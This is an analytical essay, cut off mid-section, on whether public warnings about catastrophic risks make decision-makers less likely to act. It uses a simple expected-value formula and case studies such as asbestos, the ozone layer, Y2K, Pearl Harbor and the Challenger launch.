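# Do Public Warnings About Catastrophic Risks Make Decision-Makers Less Likely to Act?

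## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

A warning is a statement to people who could act that a serious harm may occur unless somebody does something. Meteorologists warn of hurricanes, epidemiologists of new viruses, and programmers of software that will fail on a certain date. Some warnings concern existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most warners cannot remove the danger themselves, so they try to persuade a decision-maker, a person or body with the authority to take or order the protective action, such as a minister, a regulator or a company board. One way to do this is to warn publicly, which also reaches many other people.

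Some people doubt that going public is wise because, roughly, they think warnings have unintended consequences more often than decision-makers heed them. In their view, a person with a large audience should think carefully before raising the alarm. Pessimism about how audiences respond to warnings is ancient. In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra, a Trojan princess, the gift of prophecy. When she refused his advances, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her prophecies. Her name now stands for anyone whose sound warnings are not believed.

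Nobody seems to have stated the full comparison with figures behind it. The psychologist Steven Pinker came closest to an early, clear version when he wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "false alarms to catastrophic risks can themselves be catastrophic." In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he gives three reasons for worry. First, leaders may do something terrible because of a danger that doesn't exist. He argues that fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. Second, people have a limited supply of attention and anxiety, so every exotic scenario takes some away from climate change and nuclear war. The third reason, which troubles him most, is fatalism, because people who think humanity is finished anyway may see no reason to give anything up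 to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and that people have to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

Two of these reasons fit the position badly. In the missile-gap and Iraq cases, decision-makers did act on the warning, and their action caused the harm. Those cases show that a warning can do great harm, but they count against the idea that warnings don't lead to action. The survey does concern fatalism, but it reports that two gloomy beliefs occur together. It cannot show whether hearing warnings produced either belief, or whether the same people would have done more had they heard none. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, a reply to the book, finds no empirical data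 behind the thesis. Its writer also reports the opposite effect, though only from one person's experience, saying that realising how much humanity stood to lose drew them into studying the subject.

Later versions of the claim mostly concern AI and include no more numbers than earlier ones. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) quotes the commentator Gary Marcus as saying that constant talk of the end of the world "has made the situation worse". *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that such talk from technology executives may be worsening a trend of political violence. *The AGI Torment Nexus* (Axios, 2025), a post on a personal site, goes furthest and argues that decades of warnings sped up the technology they were about. Any of these arguments may be right, but the general claim that side effects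 outnumber successes, and that prominent people should therefore hold back, is still informal and has no dataset to support it.

### Three separate claims

The position runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- (a) Decision-makers seldom heed warnings.
- (b) Warnings often have unintended consequences.
- (c) Giving a warning lowers the chance that decision-makers act.

People heed a warning when it leads them to take protective action that they would otherwise have taken later or not at all. An unintended consequence is any effect, good or bad, that the warner did not aim for. A warning backfires when it makes protective action less likely, or the harm more likely, than if no warning had been given.

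Even if decision-makers seldom heed warnings, it does not follow that experts should keep quiet. Cassandra is the extreme case, in which nobody ever listens and Troy falls whether or not she speaks. Her warnings are useless, but they do not make the city any less likely to defend itself. A low rate of success makes the gain from warning small, but does not turn it into a loss.

Warnings very likely do often have unintended consequences. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) says that anyone who takes a specific step to reduce a threat is "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences", some of which may create new weaknesses or strengthen the very harm in question. If nearly every intervention has such effects, finding them after a warning tells one little about whether the warning was a good idea. The paper prefers removing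 the source of a threat to adding countermeasures, and it does not recommend doing nothing.

The claim that warnings make action less likely differs from these observations because it compares what happened after a warning with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose 100 experts each give one warning. Decision-makers act in 15 of the cases, and 30 of the warnings have some side effect. Both pessimistic observations hold, since action was rare and side effects were common. But whether the warnings made action less likely depends on how many of the 100 decision-makers would have acted anyway. The warnings helped if that number is 10 and backfired if it is 20. No one can observe the counterfactual in a single case.

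Arguments about particular warnings tend to stall on the question of what would have happened without them. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that predictions of doom from artificial general intelligence and progress in building it feed each other. Several readers raised this question in reply. One thought market forces would have produced the technology sooner or later anyway, so the real choice was between getting it with a warning and getting it without one. Another was fairly confident that the founding of OpenAI, which some trace back to early writing on AI risk, did speed up progress, but neither reader had a way to check.

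Weather forecasting allows something closer to a real comparison between places with good warnings and places with few. The World Meteorological Organization, as the science magazine Nautilus reports, credits better disaster management and more early-warning systems for higher survival rates in weather disasters, and death rates are higher in areas with fewer reliable forecasts and warnings. This evidence favors warning, but it is rough, since places with poor forecasts may also have flimsier houses and worse roads. It is less clear how far the result applies to other dangers. Engelsberg Ideas' *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics* distinguishes bad things that nobody can prevent, which call for monitoring and quick response, from catastrophes that must never happen, such as mass extinction. Researchers can compare storms because they recur every year, but they have no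 similar series of cases for extinction.

### Weighing a warning against silence

A short formula keeps the pieces apart. Let V be the value of giving a warning, compared with saying nothing:

V = (r1 − r0)B − qH − L

The chance that decision-makers act is r0 if nobody warns them and r1 if somebody does. B is the benefit of the action. The warning has a harmful side effect with probability q, and H is the size of that harm. L is the value that later warnings lose because of this one.

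If a warning raises the chance of action from 10% to 15%, and action is worth 100 (in lives, money or another suitable unit), the gain from warning is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The warning also has a 30% chance of a harmful side effect, but L is set to zero for now.

| Size of the side effect (H) | Gain from added action | Expected harm (qH) | Value of the warning (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
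| 20 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

In both rows, a side effect is twice as likely as action (30% against 15%). Counting outcomes in the archives would therefore give the same frequencies for both, even though the warning is worth giving in only one. The warning's net value changes sign when H reaches about 16.7.

Counting outcomes can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a harmful warning look good. If the side effect has a probability q of 1% and a harm H of 1,000, action is fifteen times as likely as the side effect. But the expected harm is 10, twice the expected gain, so the warning is worth −5. Comparing how often warnings succeed with how often they have side effects therefore cannot settle whether to give them.

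The formula also supports advising silence in two cases. If a warning lowers the chance of action, the first term is negative, and only a lucky side effect could justify the warning. Silence can still be the better choice when warnings increase action, provided that the side effects and the damage to later warnings outweigh the gain. So a person who advises silence doesn't strictly need to show that warnings reduce action, but does need some argument about the sizes of these effects, which the informal versions leave out.

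### What the terms conceal

B needs the most care of these terms because the danger may not be real. If p is the chance that it is real, D is the loss that action would then prevent, and C is the cost of acting, then B = pD − C. When D is 10,000, C is 50 and p is 1.5%, B is 100, the figure in the example. Decision-makers who act on warnings like that will still gain on average, even though the danger won't be real about 98 times in 100.

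In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle behind this sum, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The obvious objection is that a big enough imagined disaster would then forbid almost anything, however far-fetched the story. Price grants that this is reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. His principle is about which dangers deserve attention, and it does not establish that a public warning will help. A very large B multiplies r1 − r0 whether that difference is positive or negative, so if warnings about a danger make decision-makers less likely to act, then the worse the danger, the more harm the warning does.

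A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not occur, for reasons other than the protective action taken. The last condition is needed because a warning that worked can look the same afterwards as one that was baseless. A false alarm also does not show that the warner made a mistake. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, compares the case to fire insurance, which was not a foolish purchase just because the house never burned. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that people should expect many false alarms before a rare disaster, and should not treat them as strong evidence that it will never come. In the Iraq case, however, the action itself was a war, so if the weapons did not exist, B was negative and a more persuasive warning could only make matters worse.

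Much of the disagreement about frightening the public is about H. Another LessWrong post, *Why are people so scared of causing fear*, concedes that alarmed people may buy too much toilet paper or start a run on a sound bank, but questions how this could compare with people failing to deal with a threat because they have never heard of it. That is a good argument when listeners don't know about the danger and can do something about it. It is weaker against an attention hazard, where talking about a danger draws people to it who would otherwise have overlooked it, and H may be as large as the danger itself. *The Human Effect Requires Affect* (2020), a paper on climate communication, describes a subtler side effect called "single-action bias", in which a worried person takes one protective step, feels better and does nothing more.

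The worked example set L at zero, which was generous to the warning. Credibility is the weight an audience gives a warning because of who gives it and how earlier warnings turned out. A cry-wolf effect is a fall in response to later warnings caused by earlier false alarms. Mazur, who reviewed alarms 30 to 50 years after they were raised, lists lost credibility for regulators among the harms of acting on a false one. If L were 2, the warning in the first row of the table would be worth nothing. But silence can also reduce credibility, particularly when it takes the form of reassurance. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that when scientists dismiss a danger with weak arguments, the public may reasonably suspect public relations, and all scientists then lose credibility on questions of risk. In such a case L could be negative, and a candid warning would protect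 the credibility of later warnings.

V leaves out the consequences for the person who gives the warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. Advice to think twice before warning therefore reaches people who are already inclined to keep quiet, more to protect their reputations than to serve the public good.

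A famous voice can raise r1, but it can also raise q and H. Fame is a reason for silence only if the harm grows faster with the audience than the gain does. That could happen with an attention hazard, where every extra listener might take up the dangerous idea while the number of decision-makers stays the same. Influential people also change the chance of action when they tell everyone to relax, and Price thinks they have a duty of care then too. He criticizes the journal *Nature*, whose editors in 2023 dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks from AI.

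Each term needs different evidence. Histories of past warnings give a rough idea of r1 but are, by themselves, almost no help in estimating r0. The best evidence on the difference between the two comes from experiments that give only some people a message, and from comparisons of places or periods with and without warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues, in reply to Pinker, that how people warn matters more than whether they do. If so, r1 is not fixed, and studies of wording, speakers and the institutions that receive warnings are relevant to how far anyone can raise it. Cases of violence, fatalism and dangerous research that followed warnings are relevant to q and H, but only after checking whether the warnings caused them. The evidence on L is how people respond to an alarm after several false ones. B depends on the danger itself, and only people who know that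 danger can estimate B.

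## How often warnings have been heeded

Several writers have studied what happened after past warnings. Most of these writers started from disasters, so they mostly found warnings that nobody had acted on.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation, benzene, overfishing and asbestos. The agency asked specialists in each hazard to date the early warnings, examine how people used or neglected them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits.

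Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral that builders once used widely, had one of the longest delays. The agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. Britain first regulated asbestos dust in factories 33 years later, in 1931, and banned the last common form of the mineral in 1999, 101 years after the warning. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes, appears decades after a person breathes in the dust. The agency therefore expected many thousands of Europeans to die of it over the following 50 years, whatever governments did.

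Whether the asbestos warning counts as ignored depends on the cutoff year. As of 1930, British decision-makers had ignored it. They partly heeded it in 1931 and had acted fully by 1999. Delays also differ so much between hazards that a typical figure would mean little. The agency dates the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, and governments agreed to cut production 13 years later. The preface treats the responses to both asbestos and CFCs as too late.

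A second volume, also called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as lead in petrol, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT. Advice on the choice of topics came from the editor, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. These advisers were well placed to identify instructive failures, and a common theme of the historical chapters is that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. But the cases were not a random sample of the warnings that experts had given. The agency itself describes most of the cases in the two volumes as "false negatives", meaning that an early warning existed and nobody took preventive action.

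Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counter-terrorism, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, chose their cases even more strictly by outcome. Their book *Warnings* (2017) has seven case studies in which decision-makers ignored experts who had correctly predicted a disaster. The cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the 2008 financial crash and the rise of the Islamic State group (Washington Times, 2017), as well as the US financial regulator's failure to believe warnings about the fraudster Bernard Madoff (Shelf Awareness, 2017). Clarke told Big Think that he and Eddy call a failed warning a "Cassandra event". Warnings sometimes work, as MIT News notes in its report on one of Clarke's talks, but none of the seven case studies is about one that did.

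The book also offers a test for telling good warnings from bad, which Clarke and Eddy call the Cassandra coefficient. It has 24 factors under four headings: the warner, the decision-makers, the danger and the critics. A review by NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists some of them, including an event that has never happened before, decision-makers who lack the expertise to follow the data, and a warner with an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy stress that they are not proposing an algorithm. In another Big Think excerpt, Clarke says only that the template lets them "begin to tell who's right and who's Chicken Little", the hen in the folk tale who thinks the sky is falling.

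Several of these factors seem better at explaining why people ignore a warning than at showing whether it is true. For example, people may ignore an expert who is right because of an off-putting personality, but many cranks are off-putting too. Clarke and Eddy derived the factors from accurate warnings, so to show that the test works they would also have to score false ones, preferably without knowing which warnings were false. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), thinks Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they have explained how they do it.

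### Why books about disasters are full of ignored warnings

Suppose experts give 40 warnings about real dangers. Decision-makers heed 20 of them and avert those disasters, but ignore the other 20, and 20 disasters follow. Someone who writes a book about disasters will find an ignored warning behind every one. Readers may well conclude that decision-makers always ignore warnings, although they heeded half. If they had heeded 35 of the 40, there would have been only five disasters, but the writer would still find an ignored warning behind each.

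This mistake, selection by outcome, affects any collection of cases chosen because something went wrong. Such a collection can show how a warning failed, and it proves that some good warnings fail. But it cannot show how often they fail, because it excludes the warnings that succeeded.

A book about disasters may also count warnings that nobody clearly gave. After a war breaks out, a worried line in an old diplomatic report looks much more important than it did among hundreds of others. *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) describes how Christoph Meyer, a professor there, became puzzled by the frequent claim that people in power had ignored plentiful, high-quality warnings. *Warning about War* (2019), which he wrote with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, compares how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization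 for Security and Co-operation in Europe dealt with warnings, with a close look at the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), the book's chapter on Rwanda, re-examined the documents that earlier writers had cited as warnings of the genocide. It found that most of them contained no warning, and that they gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers had claimed. The chapter therefore disputes Rwanda's use as the standard example of a genocide that outsiders could have prevented if they had listened. In the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), Meyer and his co-authors argue that research on conflict prevention in general has counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were, because most of the analysis that officials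 received was not clearly labelled as a warning, or hedged the warning heavily, or buried it in routine reporting.

Others who have studied Rwanda disagree. In a 2015 article at Good Authority, a writer who lived in the country before the genocide argues that there were ample warnings and that governments lacked the political will to act. Hindsight can distort a memory of having seen the genocide coming, but some of the evidence dates from before the killing. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent UN headquarters a message now known as the "genocide fax". According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, UN officials refused his request to raid suspected arms caches. They told him to consult government leaders instead, even though those leaders had ties to the Interahamwe, the militia that went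 on to do much of the killing.

These two accounts can be reconciled. Decision-makers can be at fault for rejecting one clear warning even if most of the other documents that historians cite were vague. But the number of clear warnings affects estimates of how often people heed them. If researchers count 30 ignored warnings before a genocide when only five of the documents were warnings, they make the record look much worse than it was. Vague reports are also poor evidence that speaking up is useless, because their writers had not spoken up clearly. Meyer and his co-authors conclude that a lack of persuasive warnings hinders prevention as much as a lack of will does.

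Their own study cannot supply the missing rate either. All four conflicts it covers broke out, so it includes no war that a warning helped prevent.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People who think regulators are too easily alarmed have compiled their own collections of warnings that seemed to be false. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked how many of these alarms really were false. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. They found 88 cases, most of which came from four publications.

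Two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, later described the study again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's second volume. They explain that the editors of the first volume had already invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but had received no suitable ones.

The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% to 95%. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and used individual journal articles only if they found neither. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers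 usually did not count the case as a false positive.

Their full list of cases divides as follows:

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
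| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | One alleged harm is doubtful, but there are others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk may create another | Nitrites in meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the suspected risk was not real | Saccharin |

One of the four false positives was saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The American authorities required warning labels on it from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later came to think that it did so through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. Another was the food regulator's reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation. It gave no new approvals for about twenty years after concerns arose in the late 1960s, although reviews since then have found such food safe for consumers. The third came in 1971, when the Department of Agriculture had more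 corn planted because it expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". They make up four of the 88 cases, or under 5%, but the count includes only baseless alarms on which regulators acted. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism is excluded because no regulator acted on it, even though many British parents did and vaccination rates fell. More importantly, the figure depends heavily on how one treats the 32 unresolved cases. If all of them turned out to be baseless alarms on which regulators had acted, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or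 41% of the list, though that is very unlikely.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks measuring how often precaution leads to false positives is an excellent idea, but argues that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a true value. Such criteria can make even a nonexistent risk look real, in which case the researchers would find few false positives no matter how many there were.

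The list gives some support to Cox's worry. Its category of real risks includes global warming and air pollution, but also the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. Experts can also disagree about a case decades later. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because of a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner classify this scare as "the jury is still out", while Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book on old health warnings, describes it as a false alarm.

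Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the list partly so that others could try. They also suggest why so many real or unresolved risks appear on lists of false alarms. Leaked documents show that some companies recruited scientists and politicians to cast doubt on hazards linked to their products. These campaigns may well explain some of the entries, but their existence does not establish that any particular risk was real.

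Their comparison with false negatives has a more basic problem. They took the alleged false alarms from the writings of people looking for overreaction, while the agency took its ignored warnings from the suggestions of people looking for neglect, so the sizes of the two collections do not show which mistake is more common. The review does show that lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable. Even a reader who agrees with Cox about the doubtful cases would have to remove acid rain, global warming and the ozone layer from such a list.

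### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Some real dangers get onto these lists because people dealt with them. When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it is easy to think afterwards that there was never much to worry about. This is called the preparedness paradox, and it inflates counts of false alarms. Suppose there are 20 warnings about dangers that were not real, in addition to the 40 about real dangers from the earlier example. No disaster happens in 40 of the 60 cases, because people averted 20 disasters and another 20 were never going to occur. Somebody who looks only at whether disaster struck will count 40 false alarms, twice the true number.

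The response to nitrites in bacon is a small example of a heeded warning. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to preserve meat, can react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban might have led to more botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the harmful chemicals and was still protected against botulism. Hansen and Tickner report that two critics nevertheless called the case against nitrites one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

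The year-2000 computer problem is better known but harder to judge. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. Programmers had pointed this out long before, and in the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing faulty code. Some systems still failed, but there was no disaster. Decision-makers had clearly heeded the warning, but people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

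Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy and Russia, started late and spent far less, yet had no disaster either. Comparing places that responded strongly with places that did not is the right kind of evidence, but this comparison is imperfect. Countries that did little often depended less on computers, and they ran many of the same commercial programs, which the manufacturers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Defenders of the repairs add that engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed, so they were not just guessing that the faults existed.

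Both sides are probably right about part of the work. The clock tests are good evidence that many faults were real, and a bank or power company would have been reckless to leave them unfixed. The experience of the late starters suggests that organisations with less at stake could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Nobody can observe what would have happened with the old code, so the share of the money that was wasted will probably remain a matter of judgment.

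Decision-makers more clearly heeded warnings about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, which they later tightened into a phase-out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

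Without a warning, decision-makers would have had little reason to restrict CFCs. The gases were useful and not poisonous in ordinary use, and nobody can see or smell a thinner ozone layer. Even without the 1974 warning, Farman's team might have noticed the loss over Antarctica, and governments might then have acted. But they would have started later and with less idea of the cause, and ozone would have kept thinning in the meantime.

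Even so, people have classified this case differently. The European Environment Agency counts it as late action, because the damage already done would cause thousands of extra skin cancers in today's children. A 1994 book treated the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm, which is why it is one of the 88 cases. But Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that ozone loss and acid rain had never been worth worrying about, since people no longer talked about them.

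### What a fair count would need

None of these collections can show what share of sound warnings decision-makers heed. The ozone case shows that the share is above zero, and asbestos and Fukushima show that it is well below 100%, which leaves a very wide range. People may usually ignore warnings, but the books about disasters would look much the same if they didn't.

Mazur's sample of warnings is the closest to a fair one. According to Resources, he took 31 warnings about health and technology that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had selected because they became public controversies between 1948 and 1971. A warning did not have to precede a disaster or prove a false alarm to be included. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 not, although with so few cases chance alone could easily move the valid share to anywhere between about 40% and 75%. This share measures whether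 the warnings were true, not whether anybody heeded them. Because the sample includes only controversies, it also leaves out warnings that officials quietly accepted and those that nobody noticed.

A better sample would start from a list compiled before anyone knew how the warnings would turn out, such as every safety petition a regulator received in a given year. It should include private warnings, because a minister who acts on a confidential memo may leave journalists nothing to report. The researchers would need a written definition of a warning, so that they do not count vague remarks as warnings in hindsight. They would also need to set a deadline for action, or report results for several deadlines, since a warning like the one about asbestos can count as ignored after 30 years and heeded after 100. Ideally, the people who judge whether a danger was real would not know whether anyone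 had acted on the warning.

All this would give a decent estimate of r1, the chance of action after a warning, but not of r0, the chance without one. To estimate r0, researchers would have to find similar dangers that nobody warned about. Such cases are much harder to collect, because if officials quietly removed a danger that nobody had mentioned, there may be no record of it.

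## Where warnings stall, and what designers of systems can change

Six things have to happen before a warning protects anybody. Someone must receive it, pick it out from everything else that arrives, believe it, and pass it to a person with authority. That person must decide that the danger justifies acting now, and people must then act in time. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and the fix depends on which step failed.

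A warning can stall before it reaches the people who need it, as happened on the morning of 7 December 1941. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, warned his commanders in the Pacific that Japan was about to deliver what amounted to an ultimatum and told them to be on alert. The army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so the message went by commercial telegraph. It reached the general in charge there hours after Japanese aircraft had attacked the fleet at Pearl Harbor. A simple, inexpensive fix is to keep a second channel and treat an urgent warning as unsent until the recipient confirms it.

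### Signals and silence at Pearl Harbor

Pearl Harbor is better known as a failure to recognize the warnings that did arrive. In a 1962 book, RAND researcher Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the attack surprised Americans because they missed the signals amid the noise (summarized in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019). Signals were the information that pointed to the coming attack, and noise was all the other information analysts had to read. The two are much easier to tell apart in hindsight.

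Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model to find out when a careful analyst should have raised the alarm before Pearl Harbor. Their imaginary analyst works in the US Navy's War Plans Division and starts on 27 November, the day after the last report that placed Japan's aircraft carriers in home waters. From then on, American listening stations hear nothing from the carriers.

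After each twelve hours of silence, the analyst revises the probabilities of where the carriers are and which of six places they will attack. She then works out how soon they could arrive, and compares the expected loss from calling an alert now with that from waiting for more information. The silence is evidence of where the carriers are because, in the model, a working station has an 80% chance of picking up nothing if they are at home or out in the open ocean, but only a 20% chance if they are near the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was normally heavy.

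The real analysts handled the silence worse. Some of them reported "No indications of any movement any Fleet units", which could mean that the carriers had stayed at home or that nobody knew where they were. On 1 December naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. It would have helped to require analysts to say in every written report whether they had evidence that nothing was happening or just had no evidence.

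The model produces an alert for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, on 2 December, five days before the attack, although an attack there still looked very unlikely. Even on 6 December, the model's probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was only about 2.5%, and Manila was a much more likely target. The model produces the alert anyway because an alert costs very little compared with the loss it could prevent. The benefit of acting is pD − C, where p is the probability of an attack, D is the loss that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting, so the lowest probability worth acting on is C/D. (The full model also allows for the value of waiting.) Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert for Oahu at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise strike, which puts this threshold at 0.001%.

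They admit that these costs are based on their own sense of history, and that there is hardly any evidence that commanders in 1941 would have agreed with them. If an alert had cost a twentieth of the loss, the threshold would have been 5%, and a 2.5% chance of attack would not have reached it. The model also assumes that Japan will eventually attack somewhere, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption was reasonable in late 1941, but most people who warn of a catastrophe can't make it. And a threshold as low as 0.001% would trigger many alerts over the years, and people may stop responding to them.

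The date of 2 December therefore has little historical value. The method is more useful because it requires a commander to say in advance how bad a missed attack would be compared with a needless alert. The analyst then doesn't have to guess how much trouble a false alarm will cause.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger were on the telephone to NASA for hours, and few other messages competed with their warning.

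The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past the first seal and left jet-black soot behind it. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended not launching below 53°F.

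The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of the people on the call. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

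NASA's managers were right that the evidence was inconclusive. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Normally Thiokol had to show NASA that its rockets were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the reversal until days later. Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had not failed even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

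The two groups probably also started from very different beliefs. In discussing Challenger, Price notes that NASA's management told the commission it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who starts from 1 in 100,000 will need much stronger evidence than a few handwritten charts to cancel a launch. Designers can address this with a written rule, made before anyone is in a hurry, that whoever wants to go ahead has to show that it is safe.

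The warning then never reached the people with the final say. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he had decided not to take it to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the rough seas where the boosters would come down, because NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts there. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the seals because he thought his own level of management had settled it.

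The commission found it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had heard at five in the morning that Thiokol's concern was resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He had every reason to say this after seven people had died, but the episode fits a wider pattern. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems and resolve them internally instead of passing them on.

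Before the call ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed that managers had a right to decide once he had made his case. A better procedure would attach the engineers' objection, in their own words, to the recommendation and send both to the person who gives the final approval, so that the objection would reach that person even if nobody had the nerve to repeat it at eleven at night.

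### Why preparation wins few votes

An official who believes a warning still has to find the money to act on it, and the benefit may come after the next election or never be visible. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for spending on disasters. They matched federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They totaled the money each county received in the three years before an election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself in other years, adjusting for national swings, the amount of disaster damage, and the governing party's previous vote share.

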